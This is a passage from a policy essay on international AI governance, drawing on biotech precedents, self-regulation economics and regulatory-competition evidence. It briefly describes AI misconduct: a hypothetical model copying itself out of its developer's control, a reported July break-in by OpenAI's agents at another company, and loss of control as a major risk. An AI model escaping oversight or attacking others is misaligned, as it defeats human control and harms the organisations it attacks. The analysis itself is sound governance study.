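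They accept that a single regime would probably be better than a regime complex if it were legitimate, adaptable and effective, but they think politics rules it out for the climate. They also warn that a fragmented system can produce deadlock or let governments choose the weakest forum. Their argument therefore depends on a judgement about what states will agree to, and a disaster could change what states will accept. The Paris Agreement of 2015 let each country set its own target, as some governments had proposed in 2009. Nearly every country joined, but global emissions from fossil fuels were still higher in 2024 than in 2010. Nobody can say what a stricter treaty would have achieved or whether any country would have joined it.

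*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, applies the idea to AI. It proposes several institutions with different members for four jobs: building a shared scientific understanding, setting standards, spreading the benefits to poorer countries and protecting collective security. Some could include every state, others a few like-minded governments, and others companies and civil society groups. Most could start with non-binding agreements, which take less time than treaties. In 2023, by contrast, the founders of OpenAI had suggested a single agency for the most powerful systems, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

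Parts of this system now exist. The *International AI Safety Report* does much of the scientific work, and the G7's Hiroshima process does some of the standards work. Security is much harder to delegate to a small group of friendly countries, because such a group would not include both the United States and China. Carnegie acknowledges that loose systems can sharpen rivalry between the two, and cites cyberspace as a field where disagreement among major powers led to extreme fragmentation.

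### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, and they worried early on about the dangers. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (2025) describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where about 80 people sat up until midnight drinking beer and discussing the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, brought a small group together in April 1974. That July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter in the journal *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One could make bacteria toxic or resistant to antibiotics in new ways. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Many scientists protested, but all of them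 observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Physicists had been less successful in 1939, when some asked colleagues to stop publishing work on nuclear fission and a group in Paris published anyway.

The pause lasted until a meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. According to Time's *Doomsday*, 134 scientists, a handful of lawyers and 18 reporters attended. As *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* explains, the participants agreed that scientists should build containment into the design of each experiment and match it to the estimated risk. Low-risk work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, while riskier work needed special rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They agreed to postpone the most dangerous experiments.

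The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, turned this scheme into official guidelines in June 1976, almost two years after the letter. A university that broke them could lose its grants. Private companies did not have to follow them, and Congress considered several bills but passed none. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose residents were not represented at Asilomar, temporarily banned some of the experiments at Harvard and MIT. The scientists had acted much faster than any government, but public authorities made the final decisions.

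Restraint was easier because only a small number of laboratories could do the work, many of them depended on the same funder, and the delay was short. On the last evening at Asilomar, lawyers explained how much a researcher might owe after an accident, which seems to have persuaded some doubters. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that a treaty between states on those weapons took effect a month after the meeting.

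### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. Nobody knew whether the edits were safe, and the girls could pass them on to their children.

Scientists had tried to prevent this with much the same approach they used in the 1970s. *Trust in Science* (2017) describes the same sequence of informal discussions, a published call for a ban and then a large conference. The organisers of that conference, held in Washington in 2015, declared that it would be irresponsible to create edited babies before scientists had resolved the safety questions and society had reached broad agreement, but they had no way to stop anyone from doing so.

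Conditions had also changed since 1974. CRISPR was cheap, thousands of laboratories could use it, and a scientist with private money did not need to worry about a public funder. The ban had no end date, so an ambitious researcher could expect fame for being first. Several American scientists had heard about the project, but none made it public. In Ostrom's terms, the community had lost its clear boundaries and had no working monitors or penalties.

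Government rules also failed to prevent the procedure. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already prohibited it, but they had no criminal penalty of their own. In December 2019, after the children had been born, a court found that He Jiankui's team had forged ethics documents and sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then made implanting edited human embryos a specific crime.

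### What AI companies have done on their own

Frontier AI companies also adopted safety rules before governments required them. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, nearly a year before the EU's AI Act entered into force and nearly two years before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The leading companies' policies name who decides whether a model is safe enough, but those people work for the company. Some policies also let the company relax its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without similar ones.

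In April 2026 Anthropic went further and withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

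Glasswing gave defenders a head start that no law provided at the time. The head start was short because Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public in June. Anthropic, a private company, decided which organisations would get protection first, and those it left out could not appeal. It had final authority in April, but in June the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

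The companies then began to give outsiders access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Such groups can act quickly. METR reported on the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at another company about three months before California sued over it.

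Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is only partly right, because a bank examiner has legal powers and the bank cannot end the arrangement. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can also remove confidential information and ask for delays.

A METR report of November 2026 shows both the value and the limits of this access. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said separately that Anthropic's own August risk report had understated the acceleration. Outsiders could hardly have learned this from public data. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, which may well be true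 but which readers cannot verify.

### When prevention fails

Company policies mostly describe how to prevent a disaster. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that they offer little help if prevention fails and several organisations have to respond together. Suppose a model copies itself out of a company's control but cannot improve itself, so nobody knows how dangerous it is. The developer, the cloud companies whose computers it might use, power grid operators and several governments would all have to act. Under current policies, they might discuss the problem for the first time during the emergency.

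Mengesha explains the gap as another collective action problem. A company that keeps staff and computers ready for a crisis pays the full cost, while everyone shares the benefit. A company that does not know what others will do has even less reason to prepare. Other fields have at least partly dealt with the problem in advance. International health rules, for example, require governments to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear authorities use a common scale to describe accidents.

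Mengesha proposes a public registry of responses. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would check for gaps and conflicts between the plans. A company might post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act as promised, or a good plan might help it win government contracts.

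The registry could start in one country or between two allies, since Mengesha considers a global system unrealistic for now. The proposal is polycentric, but a public authority would run the registry, and most of the rewards and penalties would need government backing. Mengesha also admits that companies could file impressive plans they had no intention or ability to carry out. Joint exercises would probably expose some of these plans, though they can't show what a company will do when acting is expensive.

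### The threat of a law

Private rules often work because firms expect governments to impose something worse if those rules fail. Political scientists call this acting in the shadow of the state. Abbott and Snidal note that even ISO works under a background threat of government intervention.

Suppose an industry of 20 firms faces the threat of a law that would cost each firm $10 million, while a voluntary standard would cost each $3 million. If every firm ignores the standard, there is a 40% chance that the law will pass. If every firm follows it, there is no chance. Ignoring the standard therefore has an expected cost of $4 million per firm, so the industry is better off regulating itself.

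But each firm still has a reason to cheat. If one firm's refusal raises the chance of a law by only two percentage points, that firm saves $3 million and adds just $200,000 to its expected costs. The threat of a law is then enough to make an industry write a code but not to make each member obey it, which may partly explain the problems with Responsible Care. If one scandal would bring the whole 40% risk of a law, cheating costs the firm an expected $4 million, more than the $3 million it saves. This is more likely in frontier AI, which has few companies and close public attention, than among hundreds of chemical plants.

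On balance, this argument helps supporters of public authority, because voluntary rules depend on a government that could replace them, and weakening the government would weaken the rules. It does not show that the government needs a treaty, since a national legislature can threaten to pass a law without one. That threat also gives companies a reason to offer just enough self-regulation to make a law seem unnecessary, and Abbott and Snidal report that some corporate codes have turned out to be shams. The threat is weakest when a government wants its companies to win a race against another country, because they can then ignore a voluntary standard without much fear of a law.

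## The case against binding international control

The United States government openly wants to win such a race and rejects international control of AI partly for that reason. Its position draws on older arguments about democracy, rivalry between states, innovation, lobbying and concentrated power. Some of these arguments count against almost any binding limit, while others count only against a central enforcer or premature rules.

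### What the Trump administration rejected

President Trump rejected international control of AI in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, calling it a "globalist scheme" (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes three of his reasons. He said that whoever wins in AI "wins", and that the United States should protect its large lead over China. He said the people now warning about AI had made false predictions about global warming. He also said the Department of Justice and other law enforcement bodies could "rein things in" if necessary.

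The climate comparison is weak. Trump claimed that these people had predicted everyone would be dead in 12 years. The figure probably comes from a 2018 report by the UN's climate panel, which found that emissions had to fall by about 45% by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C. It did not predict that everyone would die. Even if some campaigners exaggerated the danger of climate change, that would be poor evidence about a different danger.

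Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a more careful case at the Security Council the next day. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes him as saying that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, Kratsios saw no reason for a pause or new global structures, and wanted countries to make their own arrangements for understanding and using the technology.

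The administration was talking to China at the same time. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that week and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. On 24 September Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later President Xi Jinping, standing beside him, said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

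The administration had also used its own powers over AI freely, most visibly when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. It objects to control by an international body, but apparently not to government control or to a limited deal with its main rival.

### Voters cannot remove an international body

If a national regulator bans a useful medical AI system, voters can elect a government that will change the law, but if the ban comes from an international body, that government must also persuade many others. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in 1999 that international organisations are unlikely ever to be democratic, because citizens already have trouble controlling their own government's foreign policy. A voter helps to choose a legislature or president, the government appoints a delegate, and that delegate may have one vote among 190.

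Drug policy shows how slowly international bodies can change a rule. In 1961 governments put cannabis in a category of the UN drug convention meant for especially dangerous substances with little medical value. The UN's drugs commission removed it from that category only in December 2020, by 27 votes to 25, long after many countries had begun to allow its medical use. The convention did not stop Uruguay and Canada from legalising recreational use in the meantime, though doing so breached it.

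Bengio and colleagues count reduced sovereignty and reduced flexibility among the drawbacks of coordination. Negotiators can often lessen one only by worsening the other. If every change needs every member's consent, no country has to accept a rule its government opposes, but one government can block an urgent update. Majority voting makes updates quicker but binds the minority to rules it voted against. The Montreal Protocol combines the two methods. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, while each state decides for itself whether to accept limits on new ones.

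Defenders of treaties reply that states join by choice and can leave. The Council of Europe's AI convention requires only about three months' notice to withdraw. But this freedom means less if a treaty has strong trade penalties, which are meant to make leaving expensive.

A better reply is that voters are not in control without a treaty either. People in Kenya cannot vote out the American or Chinese officials who decide how much risk frontier developers may take. A common rule would give Kenya's government some influence over that decision. Robert Keohane, Stephen Macedo and Andrew Moravcsik also argued in 2009 that international institutions can improve democracy at home, for example by making it harder for a well-organised minority to get its way.

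Governments without free elections can oppose binding control by appealing to sovereignty, but hardly by appealing to democracy. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that Russia's deputy ambassador told the Security Council that each state should decide its own controls on AI and that dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus. This approach would protect a government from foreign interference whether or not its people had chosen it.

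The democratic argument counts against a central body that can change or enforce rules without its members' consent. It has much less force against a treaty that a parliament approves and can leave, or against shared standards that national regulators apply.

### Restraint binds the honest

A treaty may slow only the countries that obey it. A closed state can hide a secret programme more easily than a democracy, where a journalist, a court or an unhappy employee may expose it, so the same treaty restrains the two unequally. After the United States had given up its biological weapons programme, the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

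Suppose two rival countries agree to slow AI development for a year. If both comply, each gains 10 from the lower risk of an accident. If one secretly continues, the honest country falls behind and loses 40. Having no agreement is worth 0. The honest country therefore gains on average only if the chance that its rival cheats is below 20%. If inspectors could catch cheating early enough to limit the loss to 5, the honest country would gain on average as long as that chance was below about 67%. The value of an agreement therefore depends largely on whether inspectors can detect cheating in time, which is a hard technical question.

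The risk of an agreement also depends on how much a country could gain by cheating undetected. Soviet cheating did the United States little military harm, because American leaders relied on nuclear weapons and had judged biological ones to be of limited use. Trump's claim that the winner in AI simply "wins" implies a much larger loss from cheating on an AI agreement. If he is right, even a small chance of cheating could make an agreement too risky.

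But the claim assumes that the winner can control what it builds. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, points out that the heads of the leading American developers are less confident. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly supported him. Trump, however, called the existential threat a "hoax". At the Security Council, Amodei named loss of control as one of two major risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). If the winner could not control its system, it would suffer the resulting disaster along with everyone else.

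A large lead is also a reason for more caution. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, when everyone's capability is known, the leading team takes more precautions as its lead grows, because it can do so and still win. If the United States is ahead of China "by a lot", as Trump said, it could give up some of that lead to improve safety. However, this is an argument for American caution and for keeping the lead, and a treaty might not help with either.

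UN Secretary-General António Guterres answered the rivalry argument by telling the General Assembly that Cold War rivals accepted that they had to manage a shared danger to their existence, and that AI requires a similar response, the South Korean news site iNews24 reported. The comparison is encouraging, but the United States and the Soviet Union reached their main nuclear agreements after both had large arsenals, so neither had to give up the chance to build one first.

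Amodei's proposal to the Security Council allows for this difficulty by starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems for verifying each other's commitments, and later a global alert system. At each stage, a government would have to trust its rivals only about as far as it could check on them.

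At its strongest, the rivalry argument counts against every binding limit on what a leading state may build, even if no central body enforces it, but not against promises that both sides would want to keep anyway. Notifying the other side of an AI incident gives away some information without putting either side behind, so the administration could propose such notices to China without contradicting its main argument.

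### Early rules and unseen benefits

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that governments should let people experiment with new technologies by default and intervene only if someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. People see the accidents that a new product causes but not the useful products that inventors abandoned because they could not get permission. Thierer's main example is the internet. In the 1990s American firms could open an online business without asking a regulator first, and he credits this policy with much of the industry's growth.

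The argument is strongest when mistakes are easy to correct. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of bringing benefits worth 100 and a 20% chance of causing harm. If governments can limit the harm to 10, allowing the technology is worth 80 − 2 = 78 on average. A ban is worth 0, and nobody learns whether the technology was safe. But if the harm is irreversible and reaches 1,000, allowing the technology is worth 80 − 200 = −120. With these odds, a ban is better once the harm exceeds 400.

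Thierer's default therefore suits a new photo app better than a system that might help someone make a pathogen, and he allows for exceptions of this kind. The disagreement is about who should bear the burden of proof, since developers often cannot show that a new system is safe and critics often cannot show that it is dangerous.

Even if governments need rules, they may learn more by having different ones. The economist Charles Tiebout described in 1956 how families choose between towns with different taxes and services, with some accepting higher taxes for better schools. Countries could similarly try different rules for a technology and copy the ones that worked.

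The thalidomide disaster supports this view. A West German company began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and women in dozens of countries took it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. The drug never went on general sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence of safety. Under a common licence based on West Germany's decision, the United States would not have been free to be stricter, and the drug would have harmed many more children.

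Even if countries adopted identical laws, the results might differ. Theodoros Evgeniou and Ludo Van der Heyden, professors at the business school INSEAD, point out that enforcement varies from place to place and that a country can copy a law without sharing its purpose. A government might adopt foreign rules to attract trade and investment, then drop them once its economy was large enough. They prefer the Swiss practice of leaving much regulation to the cantons, where people more easily agree on goals. But their objection is to common rules among countries that don't share goals, and they also want a new UN agency or similar organisation in which governments would work out common goals and values for technology.

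Tiebout's model assumes that one town's services do not affect people in another, and Tiebout accepted that towns might need to combine where such effects mattered. The model therefore fits a consumer chatbot better than an engineered pathogen, since nobody can avoid a pandemic by moving to a country with better laboratories. Other countries could learn from West Germany's mistake with thalidomide before they repeated it, but a pandemic might leave them no time to do so.

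Governments can also make early rules easier to change. American officials issued strict guidelines on recombinant DNA in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as experiments proved less dangerous than many had feared. A treaty can have an expiry date. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 was initially set to last 25 years, and its members then extended it indefinitely.

The innovation argument counts mainly against rules made too early and detailed rules that every country must follow, not against a common limit adopted once there is good evidence of severe harm across borders. Waiting for that evidence is risky, though, because by then firms and users may depend on the technology too much to change it.

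### Rules that incumbents want

Opponents of regulation also doubt that rules will serve the public. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. An established firm may prefer a law that keeps out competitors over a subsidy, because new firms would also claim the subsidy. Stigler observed that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline to launch since the board's creation in 1938.

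Stigler used truck regulations from the 1930s as a more detailed example. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more. Road safety could hardly explain the difference. A truck that ran between two stations competed with the railway, while one that served a single station brought it business.

Capture works because the gains from a rule can go to a few companies while the losses are spread thinly over many people. Suppose a rule brings five large companies $200 million each and costs a billion users $2 each. The users lose $2 billion and the companies gain only $1 billion, so the rule makes society poorer. But each company has good reason to spend millions on lobbying for it, while hardly any user would take the time to fight a $2 loss.

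Roytburg notes that a few well-funded companies can most easily meet demands for extensive testing, verification and a coordinated pace in frontier AI. A $20 million safety audit would cost a company earning $10 billion a year 0.2% of its revenue, but would cost a company earning $50 million 40%. Regulators can reduce this disadvantage by exempting small developers, but that becomes risky if a small developer can build a dangerous model.

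Leading countries, like leading companies, can use safety rules to protect their lead. At the Security Council, Pakistan warned that measures in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a criticism of American export controls on advanced chips, or of rules that would favour a few top models over open ones. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 countries and no major Western democracy.

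Stigler's theory has exceptions. Congress ended federal control of airline routes and fares in 1978, although most large airlines opposed the change. Two years earlier, Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, had revised the theory to account for politicians balancing an industry's support against the votes of its customers. Incumbents can also benefit from having no rules, for example when this saves them from paying for the harm they cause.

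Regulatory capture threatens national rules as well as international ones, so it gives no general reason to prefer national rules. Companies in different countries often want different things, which could make an international rule harder to capture. But if the leading companies agree, they have to win only once to get a rule that applies everywhere, and voters will find it harder to repeal. The capture argument is strongest against central licensing and any licence that only large firms can afford. It doesn't rule out a ban on a specific dangerous practice that binds large and small firms alike.

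### A contest between governments and firms

Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that governments compete by using AI rules, privacy law and intellectual property law to promote their national interests. Japan, for example, amended its copyright law in 2018 to let developers train AI on protected works in many cases, which makes the country more attractive to them. Companies also compete, and sometimes try to capture the rules to serve their own interests.

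Governments then have to choose between arbitrage and fragmentation. They can prevent arbitrage by applying their own rules to every company that sells in their market, but a company selling in 40 countries may then have to follow 40 sets of rules. If complying with each set cost $5 million, the total would be $200 million, which a large company could afford but a start-up could not. The differences between national rules that Tiebout's followers admire can therefore also protect incumbents.

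Lancieri expects some governments to deal with this by forming clubs of countries with similar interests and common rules. But he also expects resistance to harmonisation and a pull towards isolation, because the stakes are high and interests differ. He relies on examples from competition policy, privacy, intellectual property and cloud computing, where mistakes rarely threaten many lives. Fear of a shared disaster could make governments more willing to cooperate than these examples suggest.

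Events in 2026 have so far fitted the prediction quite well. More than 20 mostly European countries called for safety measures, China built its own organisation, and the United States rejected global control. Clubs like these can spare companies some duplicate paperwork, but they do little about the race between the United States and China, because the two belong to different clubs or to none.

### A body able to stop a technology everywhere

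To stop a dangerous AI project anywhere in the world, an enforcer would have to know what large data centres were computing and be able to shut them down. Its officials could use the same powers against a political movement or country they disliked. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks the world might one day need such powers, described an extreme version in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He wrote that if ordinary people could make weapons of mass destruction at home, prevention might require everyone to wear a device with cameras and microphones. He acknowledged that a government could badly abuse such a system.

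The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a worldwide tyranny could last much longer than a national one. Some totalitarian governments have reformed partly because their leaders could see that freer countries were richer and stronger. Under a world government, there would be no freer countries for leaders to compare their own with or for opponents to flee to. Caplan therefore considered moves towards world government dangerous in themselves, even if they were meant to prevent a disaster.

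Yet a lack of common rules could also concentrate power, because one company or state with far better AI than anyone else might dominate the rest. According to Xinhua, Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that concentration of power was one of three major threats requiring international cooperation, along with catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

Clément Delangue, head of the AI platform Hugging Face, shares the fear of concentration but prefers open models as the remedy. He told the Council that control by a few companies and countries was a greater risk than powerful AI itself. When OpenAI's agents attacked his company in July, his team tried to defend it with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. Open models spread power more widely, but attackers can use them too.

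Negotiators could also divide the powers of an international body. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can examine nuclear sites and report violations to the Security Council, but they cannot punish a state. This limits the agency's ability to abuse its position, but also its ability to stop a determined government. The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so the Council could not force either to end an AI project.

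The fear of concentrated power is a strong argument against central enforcement. A body that could overrule both Washington and Beijing would have roughly the power that Caplan feared, and a weaker one could not stop a project either government was determined to continue. But the two governments could agree on limits without creating such a body. Each would police its own developers and could resume development if the other broke the agreement. That threat would be credible only if resuming seemed less dangerous to them than the violation.

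## Does competition lower safety standards?

The case for joint rules depends heavily on the premise that countries and companies that take more care than their competitors are put at a disadvantage. If this premise is wrong, a country or company loses little by acting first, though governments still have to deal with harm that crosses borders. Economists and political scientists have tested the idea for decades in taxation, labour law, pollution and shipping. The evidence from AI is newer and much more limited.

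### What a race to the bottom predicts

The race-to-the-bottom theory predicts that governments will lower their standards in response to rivals, so a decline in standards does not by itself show a race. A government may cut its safety inspectorate in a recession to save money, while its competitors change nothing. Two governments may repeal the same rule because each has learned that it is useless.

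A country in a race to lower standards should react when a competitor loosens its rules but not when one tightens them, because a stricter competitor poses no threat. A country that follows its neighbours in both directions may instead be imitating them or responding to voters who compare the countries.

Rising standards are evidence against the theory, but they don't refute it. A government with a safety level of 3 might want 8 but settle for 5 because it fears losing business. An observer would see an improvement, even though competition kept the level three points lower than the government wanted. This effect, often called regulatory chill, is hard to measure because nobody can observe the level the government would have chosen without competition.

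### Delaware and the race of laxity

In the late nineteenth century, most American states limited how large a company could grow and what business it could do. New Jersey relaxed its company law and collected large fees from the firms that registered there. Delaware copied the law. When New Jersey tightened its rules in 1913, under Governor Woodrow Wilson, companies registered in Delaware instead.

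Justice Louis Brandeis told this history in a 1933 Supreme Court dissent, *Liggett v. Lee*, and called the race one "not of diligence but of laxity". In 1974 William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, took up the argument in the *Yale Law Journal*. Cary thought Delaware favoured managers over shareholders to protect its fee income, and wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

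Even this original example is disputed. The lawyer Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose home state let managers cheat shareholders, so managers who wanted cheap capital would choose a state with laws that protected investors. Robert Daines found in 2001 that Delaware companies were worth somewhat more than similar companies registered elsewhere, which supports Winter. Guhan Subramanian then found that this advantage disappeared after 1996.

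Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, made the best-known challenge to the theory in 1992. American politicians had justified federal pollution laws partly by saying that states would otherwise undercut each other to attract factories. Revesz answered that states compete for factories much as shops compete for customers, and that this competition usually gives residents what they want.

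If a filter costs a factory $5 million a year and spares local people $8 million of harm, a state can require the filter and cut the factory's taxes by $5 million. The factory is as well off as before and the residents gain $3 million, so a state that competes sensibly has no reason to drop the filter. Revesz added that a federal minimum for pollution would not end the competition, since states could undercut each other on taxes or workplace safety instead.

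The argument has two weak points. First, a state that badly needs the tax revenue may relax the filter rule rather than cut the tax. Second, if $5 million of the $8 million harm falls on the next state, the filter prevents only $3 million of harm at home, less than its $5 million cost, so the state will not require it. Revesz accepted that pollution crossing state lines justifies federal rules. Transnational technology risks cross borders by definition, so his result is much less reassuring about them than about pollution that stays within one state.

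### Tax, trade and pollution

The clearest evidence of a race to the bottom comes from corporate tax. Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano (2008) studied 21 rich countries from 1982 to 1999, when the average headline rate fell sharply from nearly 50%. Controlling for differences such as the size of the economy, they estimated that a country cut its rate by about 0.7 percentage points when the weighted average of the other countries' rates fell by one point.

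The response appeared among countries that let capital move freely, where competition for investment should matter. A fashion for low taxes could produce a similar pattern, but it would have no special reason to take hold in those countries. Governments also closed many loopholes as they cut rates, and their revenue from the tax mostly held up, so even here competition did less damage than the headline figures suggest.

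Trade can also raise standards. Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski (2006) studied firms' adoption of ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for managing environmental effects, in 108 countries over seven years. Firms adopted it more in countries whose main export markets had already done so. Exporting a lot did not by itself increase adoption, so the effect depended on where the exports went, which fits the California and Brussels effects. However, the standard requires firms to have procedures and does not limit pollution, and a firm can show a foreign buyer a certificate more easily than it can prove that it pollutes less.

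Governments have good reason to race only if firms actually move. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor (2008) studied 130 American industries and their trade with Canada and Mexico between 1977 and 1986. Imports grew most in the industries where the cost of controlling pollution had risen most, but the rise in that cost explained only about a tenth of the growth in trade for the average industry. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the research in 2017 and similarly concluded that strict environmental rules reduce jobs and trade somewhat in the short run, mainly in a few industries that use a lot of energy or pollute heavily, but that these losses are small compared with the effects of other influences on where firms produce, such as wages and distance to customers.

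This weakens the case for a race to the bottom but does not rule one out, because politicians act on the fear that firms will relocate, and a firm can threaten to leave even if it has no intention of doing so.

### Laws that stay while inspectors go

A government can help its firms without changing the law by enforcing it less. If the fine for a violation is $10 million and inspectors catch one violator in ten, a firm that cheats expects to pay $1 million. Halving the number of inspectors might cut that to $500,000, the same as if parliament had halved the fine, but hardly any voters or trading partners would notice.

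Labour standards seem to work this way. Ronald Davies and Krishna Chaitanya Vadlamannati (2013) studied 135 countries from 1985 to 2002, scoring labour law separately from how well workers' rights were protected in practice. Like Devereux and colleagues, they estimated how each country's score responded to other countries' scores. When standards fell elsewhere, they tended to fall at home too. The link was stronger in developing countries than in rich ones. It was also stronger for practice than for law, so a study of laws alone would understate the competition.

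David Konisky (2007) ran a stricter test on American states' enforcement of federal laws on air, water and hazardous waste. The law was the same everywhere, so only enforcement could vary. Between 1985 and 2000, states did adjust their enforcement in response to the states they competed with, but they followed stricter competitors as well as laxer ones, which is not what a race to the bottom predicts.

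The two results are reasonably consistent if governments watch each other closely and their other goals determine whether they become stricter or more lenient. In the United States, the federal Environmental Protection Agency could also step in when a state did too little, which may have limited how far enforcement could fall.

### Ships that choose their country

Shipping comes as close as any industry to a pure race to the bottom, and it also shows how one can stop. Every merchant ship must be registered in a country, whose flag it flies and whose government is responsible for its safety. The owner can choose almost any country. In the 1920s some American owners registered ships in Panama, partly to serve alcohol during Prohibition and partly to pay lower wages. Liberia opened a register in the late 1940s. These countries earned fees from ships that might never visit them, and a country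 that demanded expensive repairs could lose shipowners to one that did not. Today more than 70% of the world's shipping tonnage is registered outside the owner's country.

Critics call these flags of convenience. In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker under the Liberian flag, ran aground off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil. The spill harmed France, which had no say in how Liberia supervised its ships.

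European governments used their existing authority over ships in their ports rather than trying to make Liberia stricter. In 1982 the maritime authorities of 14 countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, a non-treaty agreement to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at their ports. Inspectors could hold a dangerous ship until the owner repaired it. They applied the main international safety conventions to every ship, including ships from countries that had never joined those conventions, so an owner gained nothing by choosing such a flag.

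Owners lose income while their ships are detained in port. Suppose poor maintenance saves an owner $150,000 a year and a detention costs $400,000 in repairs and lost business. Neglecting the ship saves money only if the chance of detention is below 37.5% a year. The inspectors later made neglected ships more likely to be detained by concentrating on the worst ones. Since 1999 they have published white, grey and black lists of flags, based on how often they detain each flag's ships. Under a system introduced in 2011, they inspect high-risk ships about every six months and low-risk ones every two or three years.

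This gave registers a reason to compete on reputation, since ships under a bad flag now face extra inspections and delays. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, two of the largest open registers, have both reached the white list. In *Flagging Standards* (2006), the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre describes the result as a race to the middle, in which many registers raised their standards, though not to the level of the strictest maritime countries.

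Ships also became safer. Inspectors under the Paris agreement detained ships in more than 9% of inspections in 2000 and in a little over 3% in 2010. The rate has since risen to around 4%, but it is a poor guide to the whole fleet because inspectors now target bad ships. Worldwide, the insurer Allianz counted more than 200 large ships lost a year in the 1990s and 27 in 2024. Port inspection explains only part of the improvement, because satellite navigation, better hulls and a 1998 code on safety management must have helped too.

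Ships can escape the system if they can avoid strict ports. Since Western governments restricted Russian oil exports in 2022, hundreds of old tankers have carried the oil under obscure or even false flags, mostly between ports that do not enforce those restrictions. The owners of these tankers are again drawn to flags with lax oversight.

AI has no exact equivalent of a port. Selling a model in Europe is like calling at a port there, but a developer that uses a dangerous model only inside its own offices never has to enter any market.

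### What AI companies say about their rivals

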